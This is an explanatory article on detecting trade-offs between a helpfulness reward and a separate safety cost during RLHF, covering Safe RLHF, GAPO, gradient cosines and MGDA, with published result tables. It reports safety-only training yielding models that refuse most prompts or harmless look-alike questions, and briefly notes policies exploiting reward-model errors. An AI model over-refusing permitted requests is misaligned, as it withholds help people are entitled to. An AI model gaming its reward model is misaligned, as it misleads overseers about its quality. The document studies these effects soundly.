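# Detecting when reward optimisation trades off against a separate safety objective during RLHF

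## What are the two training signals, and when do they conflict?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The method suits qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness and safety. These two can conflict, because a complete answer to a dangerous request is usually harmful. Some developers therefore train on two separate signals, a score for helpfulness and a score for harm. They then need to find out whether raising helpfulness is increasing harm, which is hard to answer partly because researchers use the word "conflict" for at least four different things.

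### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, on those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the scores.

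The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every response a hidden score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Developers train the network by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the human comparisons. This loss shrinks as the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

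In the reinforcement learning step the language model goes by the name of policy. For a prompt x it defines a probability π(y|x) for every possible response y, and training aims to raise the average reward of the responses it samples. The setting is simpler than a game or a robot task: one prompt, one response, and normally one score for the whole response. The difficulty is that sampling words is a discrete choice, so there is no direct way to differentiate the score with respect to the parameters. The policy gradient gets around this:

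gradient of average reward = average of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable. The advantage A is how much better the response scored than some baseline. If four responses to a prompt score 2, 3, 3 and 8 and the baseline is their average, 4, then their advantages are −2, −1, −1 and +4, so the update makes the last response more likely and the others less likely. A baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce its noise. Some noise always remains because the algorithm uses a finite batch of samples.

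Most experiments on this subject use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO trains an extra network to predict the reward at each token (a word or piece of a word) and measures advantages against that prediction. It also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours. GRPO has no prediction network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between scores, which matters when there are two signals. A group whose responses differ only slightly in safety can produce advantages as large as those from a group containing one very unsafe response.

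Neither algorithm should maximise reward without limit. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and optimising hard against it has degraded the quality of responses in earlier work. The usual objective therefore subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. In practice, the divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over sampled responses. If the policy now gives a response ten times its starting probability, the difference in logs is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.23 points of reward.

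### A separate model for harm

RLHF does not require two separate training signals. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that standard RLHF generally trains a single reward model to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, or combines the outputs of two models by some rule of thumb. With a single reward model, a rising score can hide a fall in safety.

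*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two training signals from the annotation stage onwards, and most later work builds on its setup. Crowdworkers first checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked two responses to the same prompt, independently for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. This modest gap is what one would expect if some of the disagreement over a single ranking is really about how much safety should count.

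The paper illustrates the scheme with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B follows the instruction more completely and is better structured. B therefore ranks higher than A on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. An annotator who could give only one ranking would have to silently decide which consideration matters more.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss above. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, treating the more harmful response in each pair as the "winner" so that higher cost means more harm. They also added a term to the cost model's loss that uses the safe and unsafe labels to push the cost of harmful responses above zero and that of harmless ones below it. This fixes zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Without it, all the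 Bradley-Terry scores could shift up or down together without changing any prediction, so a limit on average cost would be arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, so zero on their scale doesn't mark this boundary. Both the reward model and the cost model are proxies, and both make mistakes.

What Dai and colleagues wanted was a policy whose every response, to every prompt, had a cost no greater than zero. They judged that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for a limit on the average:

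maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Limiting the average cost is a much weaker requirement than the original one. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is badly harmful.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, still uses this objective, with a KL penalty added. Later authors have mostly tried to strengthen the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues add a safety test on held-out prompts and release the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost passes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the separate concern that a policy that ends up within the limit may have broken it during training,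 which a check of only the final model would miss.

Reward and cost run in opposite directions, which invites mistakes with signs. The safety score removes the problem. It is the cost with its sign reversed:

safety score = −cost

Higher scores are then better on both objectives, and a lower safety score always means more harm as measured by the cost model. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same convention with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. The reward gradient g_r is the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest, and the safety gradient g_s is the direction that raises the average safety score fastest.

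### How the safety signal enters training

The simplest way to use both scores is to add them, with a fixed weight ν on safety:

combined reward = reward + ν · safety score

Dai and colleagues ran this form as a baseline with seven weights between 0.01 and 100. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* starts from a weight of one half on each objective. Its experiments also include a PPO run on the reward alone and another on the safety score alone, which can be compared with the mixed run. Because the scores are added, the learning algorithm receives only one number per response. With ν at 1, a response scoring +3 on reward and −3 on safety gets the same total as a response scoring zero on both. Detecting a conflict therefore requires recording the two scores before adding them.

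A constraint works differently, at least on paper. Dai and colleagues handle theirs with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight that rises when the average cost exceeds its limit and falls when it does not. Leaving the KL penalty aside, each update then follows

(g_r + λ · g_s) / (1 + λ)

so at any given moment a constrained run is a weighted run whose weight happens to be λ. At λ = 1 the two gradients count equally, and as λ approaches zero safety drops out of the update. There is a consequence for anyone reading the training curves. When average cost sits well below the limit, the objective allows the policy to give up some safety in exchange for reward. A falling safety score in such a run may be the constraint working as designed, and only the distance to the limit tells the two cases apart.

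Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, so both gradients contain the same KL component. Anyone comparing the gradients has to decide whether to leave it in.

The remaining option is a separate loss computed on its own data:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + γ · safety loss

The template for adding a separate loss to RLHF comes from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. As Lambert describes, its developers added a next-word prediction loss on ordinary pretraining text to recover performance lost on standard language benchmarks. Dai and colleagues used the same technique with general instruction data. Neither added loss uses safety data, and clean examples of a separate safety loss inside a full RLHF run are hard to find. Two papers come close. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives each objective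 its own preference loss and optimises those losses directly, without a reward model. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trains with GRPO, using an automatic moderation service to score responses to harmful prompts and a general reward model to score responses to harmless ones. Both of its signals are rewards, but each applies to a separate set of prompts.

If the two signals are computed on separate data, so that no response receives both scores, we can't check whether they rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. We can still compare their gradients, because both are directions in the parameter space of the same model.

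### Four meanings of "conflict"

The two signals conflict most directly when they rank the same two responses in opposite orders. On the serial-killer prompt, the reward model scores B higher than A, while the safety score is higher for A. This disagreement depends only on the two texts, so it holds whichever policy is being trained and however rarely that policy would write either response.

**Gradient conflict.** Here the claim concerns one policy at one moment. The two gradients conflict when their inner product g_r · g_s is negative, which means that a small enough step along g_r lowers the average safety score. Opposite rankings need not produce this. Suppose the policy can give only three responses to the serial-killer prompt, with these invented scores:

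| Response | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A: refusal that mentions the legal risks | 1 | 2 |
| B: full, well-organised answer | 2 | −1 |
| C: abusive, barely coherent incitement | −3 | −4 |

Suppose also that the policy has one adjustable parameter per response (its logit, which a softmax turns into a probability) and currently gives each response a probability of one third. Each component of a gradient is the response's probability times its score minus the average score, so with an average reward of 0 and an average safety score of −1, g_r = ⅓(1, 2, −3) and g_s = ⅓(3, 0, −3). Their inner product is positive (12/9, or about 1.3). Reward and safety rank A and B in opposite orders, but a small step along g_r raises safety as well as reward, because both gradients lower the probability of C.

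The agreement ends once C has almost disappeared and A and B share the probability equally. The same calculation then gives g_r = (−0.25, 0.25) and g_s = (0.75, −0.75), with an inner product of −0.375. The scores are the same as before, so the conflict comes from the change in the policy. A single measurement early in training would have missed it. *GD²PO* (2026) proposes a GRPO-style method for training on several rewards and makes the related observation that, in real samples, responses can show mild disagreement between rewards while the overall direction of the update stays clear.

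An **outcome trade-off** is a measured result in the trained model, where one objective has fallen while the other has gained. A gradient conflict does not guarantee one, because training seldom follows the reward gradient g_r alone. Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and safety gradient g_s = (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is −0.5, so a step on reward alone would reduce safety to first order. Adding the two gradients with equal weight gives the step (0.5, 1), whose inner product is 0.5 with g_r and 0.75 with g_s, so both objectives improve to first order. A first-order safety loss, meaning a predicted fall in the safety score for the combined step, would be a warning sign, though later steps may reverse it.

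*GD²PO* tracks a conflict ratio during training, and on its helpfulness-safety task the helpfulness and safety scores tended to rise together. But the method is designed to reduce conflicts between the two, so we can infer little from this result about how the scores would have moved without it.

The strongest claim about a trade-off is that it lies along the **Pareto front**, the set of attainable models on which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. No training method can remove a trade-off along this front. An outcome trade-off is far from enough to show that the models are on it. For example, training on the serial-killer prompt might move a policy from always giving A to always giving B, which raises reward by 1 and lowers the safety score by 3. This is an outcome trade-off. But there could be a response D, which declines to give instructions but discusses research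 on the causes of violence and says where a person with violent thoughts can get help. If D scores 2 on reward and 2 on safety, a policy that always gives D matches B on reward and A on safety, so neither of the other policies was on the front. Reinforcement learning only reinforces responses that the policy samples, so the run would still show a trade-off if the policy never sampled D.

The front in a published plot depends on the method used to produce it. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, varying the weight to trace the front. The resulting models were trained for a system that draws four responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. When sampled that way, they pushed the front outward compared with standard alignment, so the older front was a limit of the particular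 method used.

A run can also converge to a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves both objectives to first order. This happens when g_r and g_s point in exactly opposite directions, or when one of them is zero. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* proves that its method converges to such points, which it calls Pareto-critical. The guarantee is local, so a model that is better on both objectives may still exist elsewhere in parameter space.

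## How large is the trade-off in trained models?

The most direct test for an outcome trade-off is to train one copy of a starting model on the helpfulness reward alone, a second on the safety score alone, and a third on both. The first two runs show how far each objective falls when training ignores it, and comparing them with the third shows how much of that fall was avoidable.

Researchers expected a trade-off before these experiments. Dai and colleagues attribute the idea to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. They give the example of a refusal that is safe but unhelpful, which provides little evidence of how far the two objectives diverge in a trained model.

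### One signal at a time, then both

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* includes all three runs. Each starts from Mistral-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, and trains on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The single-signal runs and the paper's joint method, GAPO, all use PPO. GAPO rescales the two gradients, then combines them through a minimum-norm calculation. A setting called p controls the rescaling, and p = 1 gives both gradients the same length.

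The paper compares these models with three other joint methods. Safe RLHF is the constrained method of Dai and colleagues, Fast RL adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training, and MGDA uses the minimum-norm calculation without rescaling. On about 8,200 held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the average scores were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
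| Helpfulness-only PPO | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Safety-only PPO | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.79% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |

Training on either signal alone badly degraded the other objective. Helpfulness-only training cut the share of harmless responses from 69.24% to 38.88%, and safety-only training produced a model that refuses most prompts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a subtle way to make fun of someone's appearance. The helpfulness-only model wrote a joke at the person's expense. The safety-only model declined and asked for a respectful statement to work with instead. GAPO at p = 1 also declined, but suggested compliments and other ways to brighten the person's day.

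GAPO at p = 1 improved both scores over the starting model, so the starting model was not on the Pareto front, at least as measured by the reward and cost models. Training on only one signal can severely lower the other score even when a large gain in both is possible from the same starting point.

If a service sent each prompt at random to one of the two single-signal models, choosing the safety-only model 12% of the time, its average helpfulness would match GAPO's 7.48, but its average safety score would be about −8.7, against GAPO's 7.92. Even the starting model, which scores 1.78 on safety, does better than a random mixture with the same helpfulness of 2.33, which would score about −1.1. The two single-signal runs show that damage is possible, but relying on them would greatly overstate how much safety must be lost for a given amount of helpfulness.

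Some trade-off remains. GAPO at p = 1 is 2.04 points less helpful than the helpfulness-only model and 5.13 points less safe than the safety-only model, and the cost model still classed about one in six of GAPO's responses as harmful. It is unclear from the experiment whether a better method could close these gaps.

The paper also ranks the methods by the average of their two scores, which is a bad summary because the reward and cost models have unrelated scales, so the average depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying every safety score by three would not change how responses rank on safety, but it would move the safety-only model ahead of GAPO. The average also puts the safety-only model (2.92), which refuses most prompts, above the starting model (2.06).

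The results on the HH-RLHF test set are stranger, because adding a safety signal apparently made some models more helpful instead of less. GAPO at p = 1 scored 12.56 on helpfulness, well above the 9.44 of the model trained on helpfulness alone, and Fast RL, MGDA and GAPO at p = 2 also beat that model. None of the models was trained on HH-RLHF prompts, and the paper measured helpfulness and harmlessness on separate sets of them.

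One possible reason is that safety training teaches something useful for helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, where one trained on harmlessness did better than one trained on helpfulness on several adversarial helpfulness tests, including tests of factuality and precise instruction-following. The benefit is not guaranteed, though, because a reward model trained on both objectives often did much worse than the single-objective ones.

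The appendix of *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* gives the KL term opposite signs in the helpfulness and safety rewards. As printed, the safety reward would increase as the policy moved away from the starting model, and the two KL terms would cancel in an equally weighted joint run. This is probably a misprint, since Dai and colleagues use the same minus sign on a cost, where it is correct. But if the code matches the printed formula, the joint runs were freer to move away from the starting model than the helpfulness-only run, and that alone might have raised their scores.

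### Checks with other judges

All the scores above come from the same reward and cost models that supplied the training signals, so a policy that exploited their errors would look better than it is. The paper therefore also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. It tested helpfulness on 129 prompts from AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions, and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts, written to provoke unsafe answers.

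GAPO at p = 1 again did better than Safe RLHF and was competitive with the single-signal models on both qualities, so the improvement on both objectives doesn't seem to come only from the scores used in training. But GPT-4o also rated p = 1 well above p = 2, while the reward and cost models gave them similar scores. With 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a model that has become dangerous but not to rank similar methods. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much the results depend on the random seed.

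*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* trains policies with 4-billion-parameter reward models and evaluates them with larger reward models based on a 32-billion-parameter model. A policy that exploits a quirk of a small reward model therefore gains less in evaluation, unless the larger model shares the quirk.

Dai and colleagues have human judgements, which are better evidence. Their crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of responses as harmful for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, and 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. The researchers also converted people's choices between pairs of answers into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The final model gained 363.86 points on helpfulness and 237.98 on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons with Alpaca-7B and about 80% of harmlessness comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge,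 the gains were 244.91 and 268.31. People and GPT-4 both found improvement on both objectives, but they disagreed about which had improved more.

Alpaca-7B had plenty of room to improve, since over half of its answers on the evaluation prompts were harmful. Besides updating the policy, each of the three rounds brought new preference data and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round, the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The result shows that a development process with separate reward and cost signals can greatly improve both qualities, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

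A smaller comparison in the same work comes closer to doing so. Dai and colleagues took the responses from the first round, collected one overall preference for each pair instead of two separate ones, and ran ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. This is consistent with the concern that a single score can hide a weak safety result, although the two runs differed in their optimisation method as well as their labels.

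### Results on newer models

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to repeat part of the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are newer than Mistral-7B but still small and well behind the current frontier. The safety reward came from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On harmless prompts, the reward penalised refusals, and a second version added a helpfulness score. The study did not include a helpfulness-only run, so it tests whether safety training damages helpfulness but not whether helpfulness training damages safety.

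Neither of the main outcome measures relied on Jev. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own classifier, measured how often the model complied. A separate language model compared answers to AlpacaEval instructions with those of the starting model, so 50% means no change. Each cell for a trained model gives the results from two random seeds:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful compliance | Helpfulness win rate |
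|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety reward | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.0% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety reward | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Safety training made both Llama and Qwen less helpful, even with a penalty for needless refusals. Adding the helpfulness score recovered most of the loss. Llama ended up safer and more helpful than it started, as Mistral did under GAPO. Qwen became safer but remained somewhat less helpful than before.

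Results vary enough between seeds that a table of single runs can be misleading. With the safety reward alone, Llama complied with 4.0% of harmful requests under one seed and 15.3% under the other. Lee and colleagues add that checkpoints from the same run often differ more than the training conditions do. The result also depends on which prompts are used to measure helpfulness. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, the starting Qwen model refused 17.9%, but the two runs with a helpfulness score refused 70.2% and 26.6%. Testing on ordinary AlpacaEval instructions would largely miss this side effect of safety training.

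Evidence from language model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, is less encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between safety and helpfulness across its training configurations (about −0.88, R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives together gave a result on the same line, with no clear improvement on both. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning against a reward model.

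These agents could have behaved better, just as response D was a better option on the serial-killer prompt. The DPO data included models that scored highly on both objectives, often by using tools to gather information and then giving the user clear options without acting directly. Because the training method and tasks differ, these results are only weak evidence against GAPO's result on chat responses, but they are a good reason not to assume that joint training will generally improve both objectives.

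### How to read a sweep

A joint run gives one point on a plot of helpfulness against safety, and the point's position depends on how much weight safety received. In a sweep, researchers repeat the run with different weights and plot each finished model. They then discard every model that another model beats on one objective and at least equals on the other, and join the remaining points to draw the empirical front.

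Dai and colleagues used this design to test fixed safety weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They plotted each model's win rates over Alpaca-7B, as judged by GPT-4. With the two lowest and three highest weights, training over-optimised one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better results, but the improvements were smaller than those from Safe RLHF, which adjusts its weight during training. The curve through the fixed-weight models was therefore not the Pareto front, because Safe RLHF produced a model beyond it.

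The same thing happens in the GAPO table, where GAPO at p = 1 beats both Fast RL and MGDA on helpfulness and safety. Without the two GAPO rows, Fast RL and MGDA would both be on the empirical front. The trade-off between them would then look small but unavoidable, since moving from Fast RL to MGDA gains 0.41 points of helpfulness and loses 0.14 of safety. Whether a model is on the front also depends on the test set. The helpfulness-only model is on the front for PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but on HH-RLHF several joint models beat it on both objectives.

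Too few weights can make the trade-off look worse than it is. On a plot of average scores, any point on the straight line between two models can be reached by sending prompts at random to one model or the other. But the true front can lie far above that line, as it does between the helpfulness-only and safety-only versions of Mistral. The seven weights that Dai and colleagues chose give safety about 1%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% and 99% of the total weight, which leaves a large gap between the first two. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* spaces its five weights evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, so its fronts cover the middle well but leave out the extremes. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence, because one score may vary much more than the other.

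Unequal tuning is harder to spot. In the sweep by Dai and colleagues, the combined reward gets larger as the safety weight rises. If the KL coefficient stayed fixed, the penalty for leaving the starting model would be about 50 times weaker, relative to the total weight on the two scores, at a safety weight of 100 than at a weight of 1. The high-weight models might then look bad partly because they had drifted too far, even though the sweep would present this as an effect of the safety weight. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* reduces this problem by adjusting the KL coefficient during training, targeting the same divergence in each run. Learning rates, training length and the choice of checkpoint can also distort a front, especially if researchers tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

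Two further comparisons indicate how much a front depends on the training method. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* compared three methods at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A version of GAPO that accepts such weights mostly did best at 0.4 and 0.6, while a plain weighted sum of rewards did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both fronts lay entirely beyond that of the third method, which merges the parameters of the two single-signal models. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Averaged over three test sets, GRPO scored 5.107 on helpfulness and 6.411 on harmlessness, while a different rule for combining gradients scored 5.589 and 6.904. Both methods started from the same model, and the differences were much larger than the variation across three training runs.

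Repeated runs are essential because selecting a front favours lucky results. With only one seed per weight, a model that scored well on both objectives by chance stays in the plot and can displace its neighbours. But repetition takes a lot of compute. Fang and colleagues needed 21.91 hours on eight H200 GPUs for a single 100-step run on mathematics problems. Runs with shorter answers may take less time, but at that rate seven weights with three seeds each would take 19 days on the same GPUs.

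The sweep also measures the trade-off only after training has finished. A run that lost safety for fifty steps and then recovered can end at the same point as one that never lost any. A team in the middle of a large run can't train twenty more models every time it wants to know whether the next update will make its model less safe.

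## How do two gradients reveal a conflict?

A team can compute the reward gradient and the safety gradient during a run, without training extra models. It can then use them to predict how the next update will change each objective, provided the update is small. The prediction depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them, though papers often report only the angle.

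### Predicting the effect of a small step

Let S(θ) be the average safety score of a policy with parameters θ. An update moves the parameters by ηd, where d is a direction and η is the step size. A Taylor expansion gives

S(θ + ηd) = S(θ) + η(g_s · d) + terms in η² and higher powers

As η shrinks, the η² terms shrink faster than the η term. For a small enough step, the sign of the inner product g_s · d therefore decides whether safety rises or falls. If the update follows the reward gradient alone, then d = g_r and

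change in safety ≈ η(g_r · g_s)

This is why a negative inner product counts as a gradient conflict. The inner product is symmetric, so it also predicts how a step along the safety gradient would change the reward.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, with reward gradient g_r = (3, 1) and safety gradient g_s = (−1, 2). Increasing the first parameter helps reward and hurts safety, while increasing the second helps both. The inner product of the two gradients is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. A step along g_r with a step size of 0.01 lowers the safety score by about 0.01. It raises the reward by about 0.1, because the inner product of g_r with itself is 10.

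The prediction applies only near the current parameters. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two losses that share one parameter, (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20, their gradients point the same way, and increasing θ lowers both losses. At θ = 5, the gradients point in opposite directions, and increasing θ lowers the first loss but raises the second. Du and colleagues warn that a conflict at one step doesn't show that training on both losses will fail, or even that it will be slower than training on one.

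### What the cosine leaves out

The inner product depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores, so doubling every reward would double it. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients removes this dependence and gives the cosine similarity:

cos φ = (g_r · g_s) / (‖g_r‖ ‖g_s‖)

Here φ is the angle between the gradients, and ‖g‖ is the norm (length) of a gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and it has the same sign as the inner product. In the example, the norms are √10 and √5, so the cosine is about −0.14 and the angle is about 98 degrees.

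Dividing by the norms also discards the information about which gradient is larger. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define a conflict by a negative cosine, but they pair it with a second measure, gradient magnitude similarity:

Φ = 2‖g_r‖ ‖g_s‖ / (‖g_r‖² + ‖g_s‖²)

This equals 1 when the norms are equal and approaches 0 as one becomes much larger than the other. It is about 0.94 in the example. Multiplying g_r by ten reduces it to 0.14 but does not change the cosine.

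### When the combined update lowers safety

A run with two signals normally follows some combination of the gradients. For the plain sum, d = g_r + g_s, the Taylor expansion gives

change in safety ≈ η(g_r · g_s + ‖g_s‖²)

The second term is the improvement that comes from the safety part of the update, and it is never negative. The combined update therefore causes a first-order safety loss only if

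g_r · g_s < −‖g_s‖²

In the example, the summed step would lower safety only if the inner product were below −5, and it is −1. Although the gradients conflict, the summed step of (2, 3) improves both objectives, raising reward by 9 and safety by 4 per unit of step size.

Making the reward gradient longer, without turning it, changes this result:

| g_r | Inner product | Cosine | Summed step | Change in safety per unit step |
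|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −1 | −0.14 | (2, 3) | +4 |
| (15, 5) | −5 | −0.14 | (14, 7) | 0 |
| (30, 10) | −10 | −0.14 | (29, 12) | −5 |

Someone who logged only the cosine would see the same value for an update that improves safety and one that damages it. The norms have to go in the log as well. In terms of the angle, the condition for a first-order safety loss is

cos φ < −‖g_s‖ / ‖g_r‖

If the gradients have equal norms, the summed update still improves safety slightly even at a cosine of −0.9. If the reward gradient is 14 times as long as the safety gradient, as in the last row, the summed update lowers safety at any cosine below about −0.07.

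With weights w_r and w_s on the two gradients, the condition becomes

g_r · g_s < −(w_s / w_r)‖g_s‖²

In a constrained run, the ratio w_s / w_r is the Lagrange multiplier λ, so there is a break-even value for it:

λ = −(g_r · g_s) / ‖g_s‖²

For the original gradients this is 0.2. The update would lower safety at λ = 0.1 and raise it at λ = 0.3.

Likewise, reward falls to first order under the plain sum only if g_r · g_s < −‖g_r‖². This condition and the one for safety can't both hold, because the predicted changes in reward and safety add up to η‖g_r + g_s‖², which is never negative. In the first row of the table, for example, 9 + 4 = 13, the squared norm of (2, 3). If both scores fall after a summed update, the first-order prediction has failed, and the cause might be noise, too large a step, or the optimiser's changes to the gradient.

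Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a related law from the scores of responses. To first order, an objective improves if its reward covaries positively with the combined score used for training, and degrades if the covariance is negative. They extend the law to clipped losses under mild conditions. Here too, the relevant comparison is between an objective and the combined score, because comparing the two objectives with each other can show a conflict even when the update harms neither.

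### Testing whether any step could help both

An update may reduce safety to first order because of how the objectives are weighted, in which case another direction would improve both. The standard test for such a direction comes from engineering design. An early report by Jean-Antoine Désidéri, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, describes a cooperative phase of optimisation in which every criterion improves, followed by an optional competitive phase in which some criteria do not. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) proves that the algorithm converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no direction improves every criterion to first order.

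With two objectives, the algorithm looks for the shortest vector of the form

α g_r + (1 − α) g_s, with α between 0 and 1

The two gradients can be drawn as arrows from the origin, with a straight line joining their tips. The algorithm finds the point on that line closest to the origin. If this point lies between the tips, the arrow from the origin to it is perpendicular to the line. Both gradients then have the same inner product with that arrow, equal to its squared length. Unless the arrow has zero length, a small step along it improves both objectives at the same rate.

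Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the weight directly:

α = (g_s − g_r) · g_s / ‖g_r − g_s‖²

If α falls below 0 or above 1, it is set to the nearer limit. For g_r = (3, 1) and g_s = (−1, 2), α is 6/17, and the shortest combination is (7/17, 28/17). Its squared norm is 49/17, or about 2.9, so some direction improves both objectives.

Multiplying g_r by ten lowers α to about 0.015 and gives a squared norm of about 4.8, so a direction that improves both objectives still exists, even though the plain sum lowers safety. The safety loss in the last row of the table came from giving the reward gradient too much influence, and a different weighting would have avoided it.

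If the shortest combination is zero, the policy is at a Pareto stationary point. In the serial-killer example, this happened when the policy gave only responses A and B, with equal probability, because the two gradients cancel when the reward gradient gets three quarters of the weight. As Sener and Koltun note, a Pareto stationary point need not be Pareto optimal, and response D would still have been better than either A or B.

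A value near zero can also mean that one gradient has almost vanished, because the shortest combination is never longer than the shorter of the two gradients. If g_r shrank to (0.003, 0.001), the squared norm would be at most 0.00001. But the angle between the gradients would be unchanged, and a direction that improves both objectives would still exist.

Gradients in RLHF are often small for reasons unrelated to good performance. In GRPO, a group of responses with identical safety scores has zero advantages, so it contributes nothing to g_s. If a policy always gives response B to the serial-killer prompt, its safety gradient on that prompt is therefore zero, even though its behaviour is dangerous.

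Rescaling both gradients to length 1 before the calculation separates these cases. The squared norm of the shortest combination is then (1 + cos φ) / 2, which depends only on the angle φ and approaches zero only as the cosine approaches −1. It is about 0.43 for the example at either scale. If either gradient is exactly zero, the cosine is undefined and should be logged as missing, because a 0 would look like a right angle.

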